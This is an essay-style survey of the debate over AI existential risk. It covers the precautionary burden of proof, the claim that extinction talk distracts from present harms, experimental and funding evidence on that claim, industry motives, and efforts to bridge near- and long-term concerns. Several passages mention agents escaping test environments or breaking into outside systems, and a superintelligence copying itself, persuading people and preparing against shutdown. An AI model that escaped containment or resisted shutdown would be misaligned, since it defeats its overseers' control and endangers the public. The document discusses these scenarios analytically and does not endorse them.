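Huw Price, co-founder of CSER, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that people should not wait for proof, because the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack would be worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person would be worse. In both cases, the side whose mistakes would do more harm has to meet the higher standard of proof. Price concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss the risk from AI needs a very strong case.

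His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

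That limit is hard to apply because nobody has said what counts as a flight. If the whole development of AI is one flight, the limit is 1 in 10 million. If each new frontier model is a flight and companies release 50 a year, the limit allows a total risk of about 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%, over a century. Even that is far below the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, so almost everyone who has given an estimate would have to call the present risk unacceptable.

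Applied without limit, the rule would let anyone forbid anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are not tiny, which is true, although those probabilities are unreliable. The rule works better as a reason to investigate a danger than as a reason for any particular remedy, because remedies can do serious harm too. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*, for example, warns of authoritarian measures. A modest chance of catastrophe justifies research and testing, but a government needs a stronger justification to forbid people from doing something.

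### The case that it distracts

In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The editors also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, leaving less room for people with other views.

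The AI researcher Timnit Gebru made a more personal version of the charge at a human rights conference that month. She called talk of existential risk a diversion by the same people who were putting large sums into AI companies, and asked why anyone should believe people who had switched from praising AI to warning about it. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that AI's real harms deserved more attention than "end-of-humanity hype". These critics have in mind harms that people suffer now, including biased decisions, lost privacy, disinformation and fake pornography.

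El Louadi describes how the distraction might work. Governments could spend time on rules that nobody can design for machines that do not exist. The largest companies could escape competition and privacy law by presenting themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe. The public could come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

A related complaint is that wealthy countries decide which risks matter. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the people most exposed to AI's immediate effects often live in the global South, citing disinformation campaigns in Kenya as an example. It also reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although a committee there accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

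More moderate critics make the same point about priorities without dismissing the danger. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks, but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously. Writing for it in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that attention to AGI and superintelligence weakens efforts to govern the highly capable models that already exist.

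Governments may also find present harms easier to agree on. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments from their podcast interviews, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk but only 37% of those about jobs.

### What reading about extinction did to people's concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the distraction argument. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, about 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential threats, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing.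 Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later studies, participants also judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

In the first and third studies, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

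The closest thing to a distraction effect appeared in the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at a 5% threshold three or four would be expected to pass by chance even if all were false. The third study's failure to repeat the result is therefore a good reason to discount it.

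Participants rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms, although everyone dying would plainly be worse than a wave of disinformation. This suggests that they did not take extinction quite literally. A ten-point scale may also leave too little room to express the difference.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming stories do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They cannot show the effect of years of such stories, and the people who read no headlines in the experiment had already been exposed to a good deal of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a minister has limited time, and time spent on superintelligence is not available for problems such as fraud. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes made the modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"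 come at the expense of present problems.

### Evidence from funding and law

Swoboda and colleagues examined the actions of governments and companies for evidence that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They split the distraction argument into four effects that such talk is supposed to have, and asked whether each one happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would lead people to neglect present harms.

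| Supposed effect | Their reply | How strong the reply is |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better | Strong on the main cause, though warnings may have added a little |
| Executives dominate policy and ask to regulate themselves | Executives in other industries have done so too, usually by playing down the risks | Partial, since the warnings could still add to power that executives already had |
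| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Google took its image generator offline over biased and inaccurate pictures | Weak, because it rests on a few examples |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | Good for California in 2024 |

They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald. He found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while concern about extinction rose, and that organisations working on AI ethics had continued to receive funding.

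This evidence counts against the claim that work on present harms has collapsed, but distraction could happen without a collapse. In an invented example, funders spend $100 million on work on present harms and $10 million on existential risk. Two years later they spend $120 million and $80 million, so the share for present harms has fallen from 91% to 60% even though the amount has risen. Work on present harms lost nothing if the extra $70 million for existential risk came from donors who care only about extinction, but it lost a great deal if those donors would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination. Search trends and continued funding cannot distinguish the two cases.

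The 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain is a better example for the critics, because a summit has limited time and this one emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits give more time to global warming than to habitat loss. However, disinformation and surveillance also cross borders, so the reply does not fully explain the agenda.

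They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased or abusive material from a model's training data may reduce present harms, but someone worried about an AI takeover may think this does nothing to prevent one. They still find the distraction argument largely unsupported, which is a fair conclusion from the published evidence. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so readers have some reason to check the paper's choice of examples.

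### Human failings and chances to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues also examine two popular arguments that the danger needs no special attention. According to one, which they call the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed and a readiness to believe hype. On this view, people already have good reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would also reduce any existential risk, so there is little need to study takeovers by superintelligent machines.

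The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support, since badly sealed test environments contributed to several of them. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that the argument becomes empty if every possible disaster counts as a human failing. Suppose several research groups each publish a harmless result, and somebody combines the results into a dangerous system. Calling this a failure to coordinate doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

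Finding out which failings matter requires studying the disasters they could lead to. An engineer who has never considered that an agent might try to leave its test environment has less reason to check that the environment is sealed. The argument therefore supports working on ordinary carelessness but gives little reason to stop studying extreme scenarios.

The other argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. Pinker advised against building a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would need them to supply its energy and chips. They said it could do without people only once the whole economy was automated, and that people could reconsider at many points before then. Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, said in 2016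 that people would notice a threatening system and turn it off. He later saw AI as an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues divide these chances into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They doubt that the later ones would help, because a superintelligence could copy itself, break into networks, persuade people to assist it and prepare for an attempted shutdown. These abilities follow fairly easily from the definition of superintelligence, but the ability to do physical work, such as repairing a power station, does not. Vermeer's team at RAND counted the ability to run without human workers as a separate requirement, so even a very clever system's dependence on people could protect them for a time. It would protect their lives better than their freedom, since the system could need their work without letting them make decisions.

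The earlier chances are more promising, but people would have to recognise that a system is dangerous before finishing it, and then agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. Schmidt asks whether people would notice the danger, but noticing may not be enough, because companies may still disagree about the danger or fear losing to a rival.

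### Who gains from the warnings

In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and wrote that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the industry has imposed. He argues that companies have spent years encouraging a belief in brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that warnings of extinction reinforce this belief by making the inventions seem extraordinarily powerful. He wants journalists to question the industry's framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

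In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, the cigarette makers called for more research to delay regulation. In his view, AI companies also try to delay regulation, but by the opposite method of filling public debate with possible future dangers.

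If that were the companies' main strategy, their lobbyists would presumably use it. The lobbying described earlier relied much more on the race with China, including in the campaign against California's safety bill. Extinction is also a poor way to hold the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. This evidence weakens the claim that the strategy is deliberate, but companies can benefit from a frightening reputation without planning to.

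Many people who warn of the danger have no such interest. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Stuart Russell made the case as a professor at Berkeley. Academic work brings other incentives, since a centre for existential risk would struggle to raise money if nobody believed in existential risk. People who dismiss the danger can have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he argued that current problems deserved full attention.

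A motive for making a claim affects how reliable the speaker's testimony is, but not whether the claim is true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If a company would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning should leave the estimate at 5%. If an independent scientist is three times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it is not, the scientist's warning should raise the estimate to about 14%. Proof that the company profits from warnings would remove its testimony as evidence, but it would not push the estimate below 5% or change the strength of the experiments and theoretical arguments.

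Two comments from the autumn of 2026 separate whether the warnings are true from how companies use them. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) wrote for the think tank Chatham House that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as cover to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued that the public funds and fuels this technology, and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that call it an existential risk. Both positions make sense whether or not the companies are sincere. A company owes the public a better explanation for building a product it believes might kill everyone, and should stop making that claim if it does not believe it.

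### The Cambridge attempts to bring the camps together

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the Cambridge centres, tried to end this dispute before ChatGPT made it famous. Their paper *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) called the division into two camps a mistake, partly because early choices about a technology can limit later ones. For example, if governments let companies use software to decide, without explanation, who gets a loan or a prison sentence, they may find it much harder to require explanations once the software also manages the power supply.

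Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the labels. Whittlestone was then at the Leverhulme Centre, and Prunkl, then at Oxford, later became one of Swoboda's co-authors. They found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the AI in question exists now or would be much more advanced
- **Impacts:** whether the effects come soon or far in the future
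- **Certainty:** whether researchers understand the problem well or have to speculate
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest

Whether a problem is near-term or long-term is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. Biased software that exists today could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such lasting effects of present-day AI because neither those working on near-term problems nor those working on long-term ones regarded them as their subject.

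The labels also cause people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. They disagreed about whether it was already important and useful to work on the problem. Another computer scientist, Andrew Ng, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection is about certainty, and it has lost some force now that researchers can experiment on agents that misbehave.

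### One policy in four dimensions

A proposed law would require AI companies to report every case in which one of their agents enters an outside computer system without permission, even if nobody is harmed. The reporting laws in California and New York let companies decide whether to report most such cases, because those laws are aimed at incidents that injure people or raise the risk of a catastrophe.

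| Dimension | How the proposed law fits |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | It covers today's agents, and would cover more advanced ones without a new law |
| Impacts | Owners of the affected systems learn about it quickly, and over the years the reports show whether such cases become more common |
| Certainty | The break-ins are well documented, but what they imply about a superintelligence is uncertain |
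| Extremity | Most cases are small, though some may give early warning of something much worse |

Someone who cares mainly about privacy and someone who fears a takeover could both support this law, though they would probably disagree about its scope. The privacy campaigner might want companies to report software that wrongly refuses people welfare payments, which is an immediate and certain harm. The person who fears a takeover might want them to report agents that copy themselves inside a company's own network, even if no outsider has been harmed yet. The four dimensions show that both are asking for additions to the law, and these compete only for the regulator's time.

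*Bridging the gap* recommends this kind of cooperation, which it calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from legal theory. People settle on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it, much as judges can reach the same verdict from different principles. An essay in TIME argues that present harms and the risk of extinction have common causes, including private companies' freedom to decide which risks are acceptable for everyone else. Giving the public a say in those decisions would help with both.

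A long pause in AI development is a much harder case because its main benefit would be to prevent an extreme and uncertain harm from AI that does not exist yet, while some of its drawbacks would be immediate. People who doubt the danger would need other reasons to accept those drawbacks, such as protecting jobs or limiting the power of the largest companies. If those reasons are not enough, the two sides must argue about how likely the catastrophe is.
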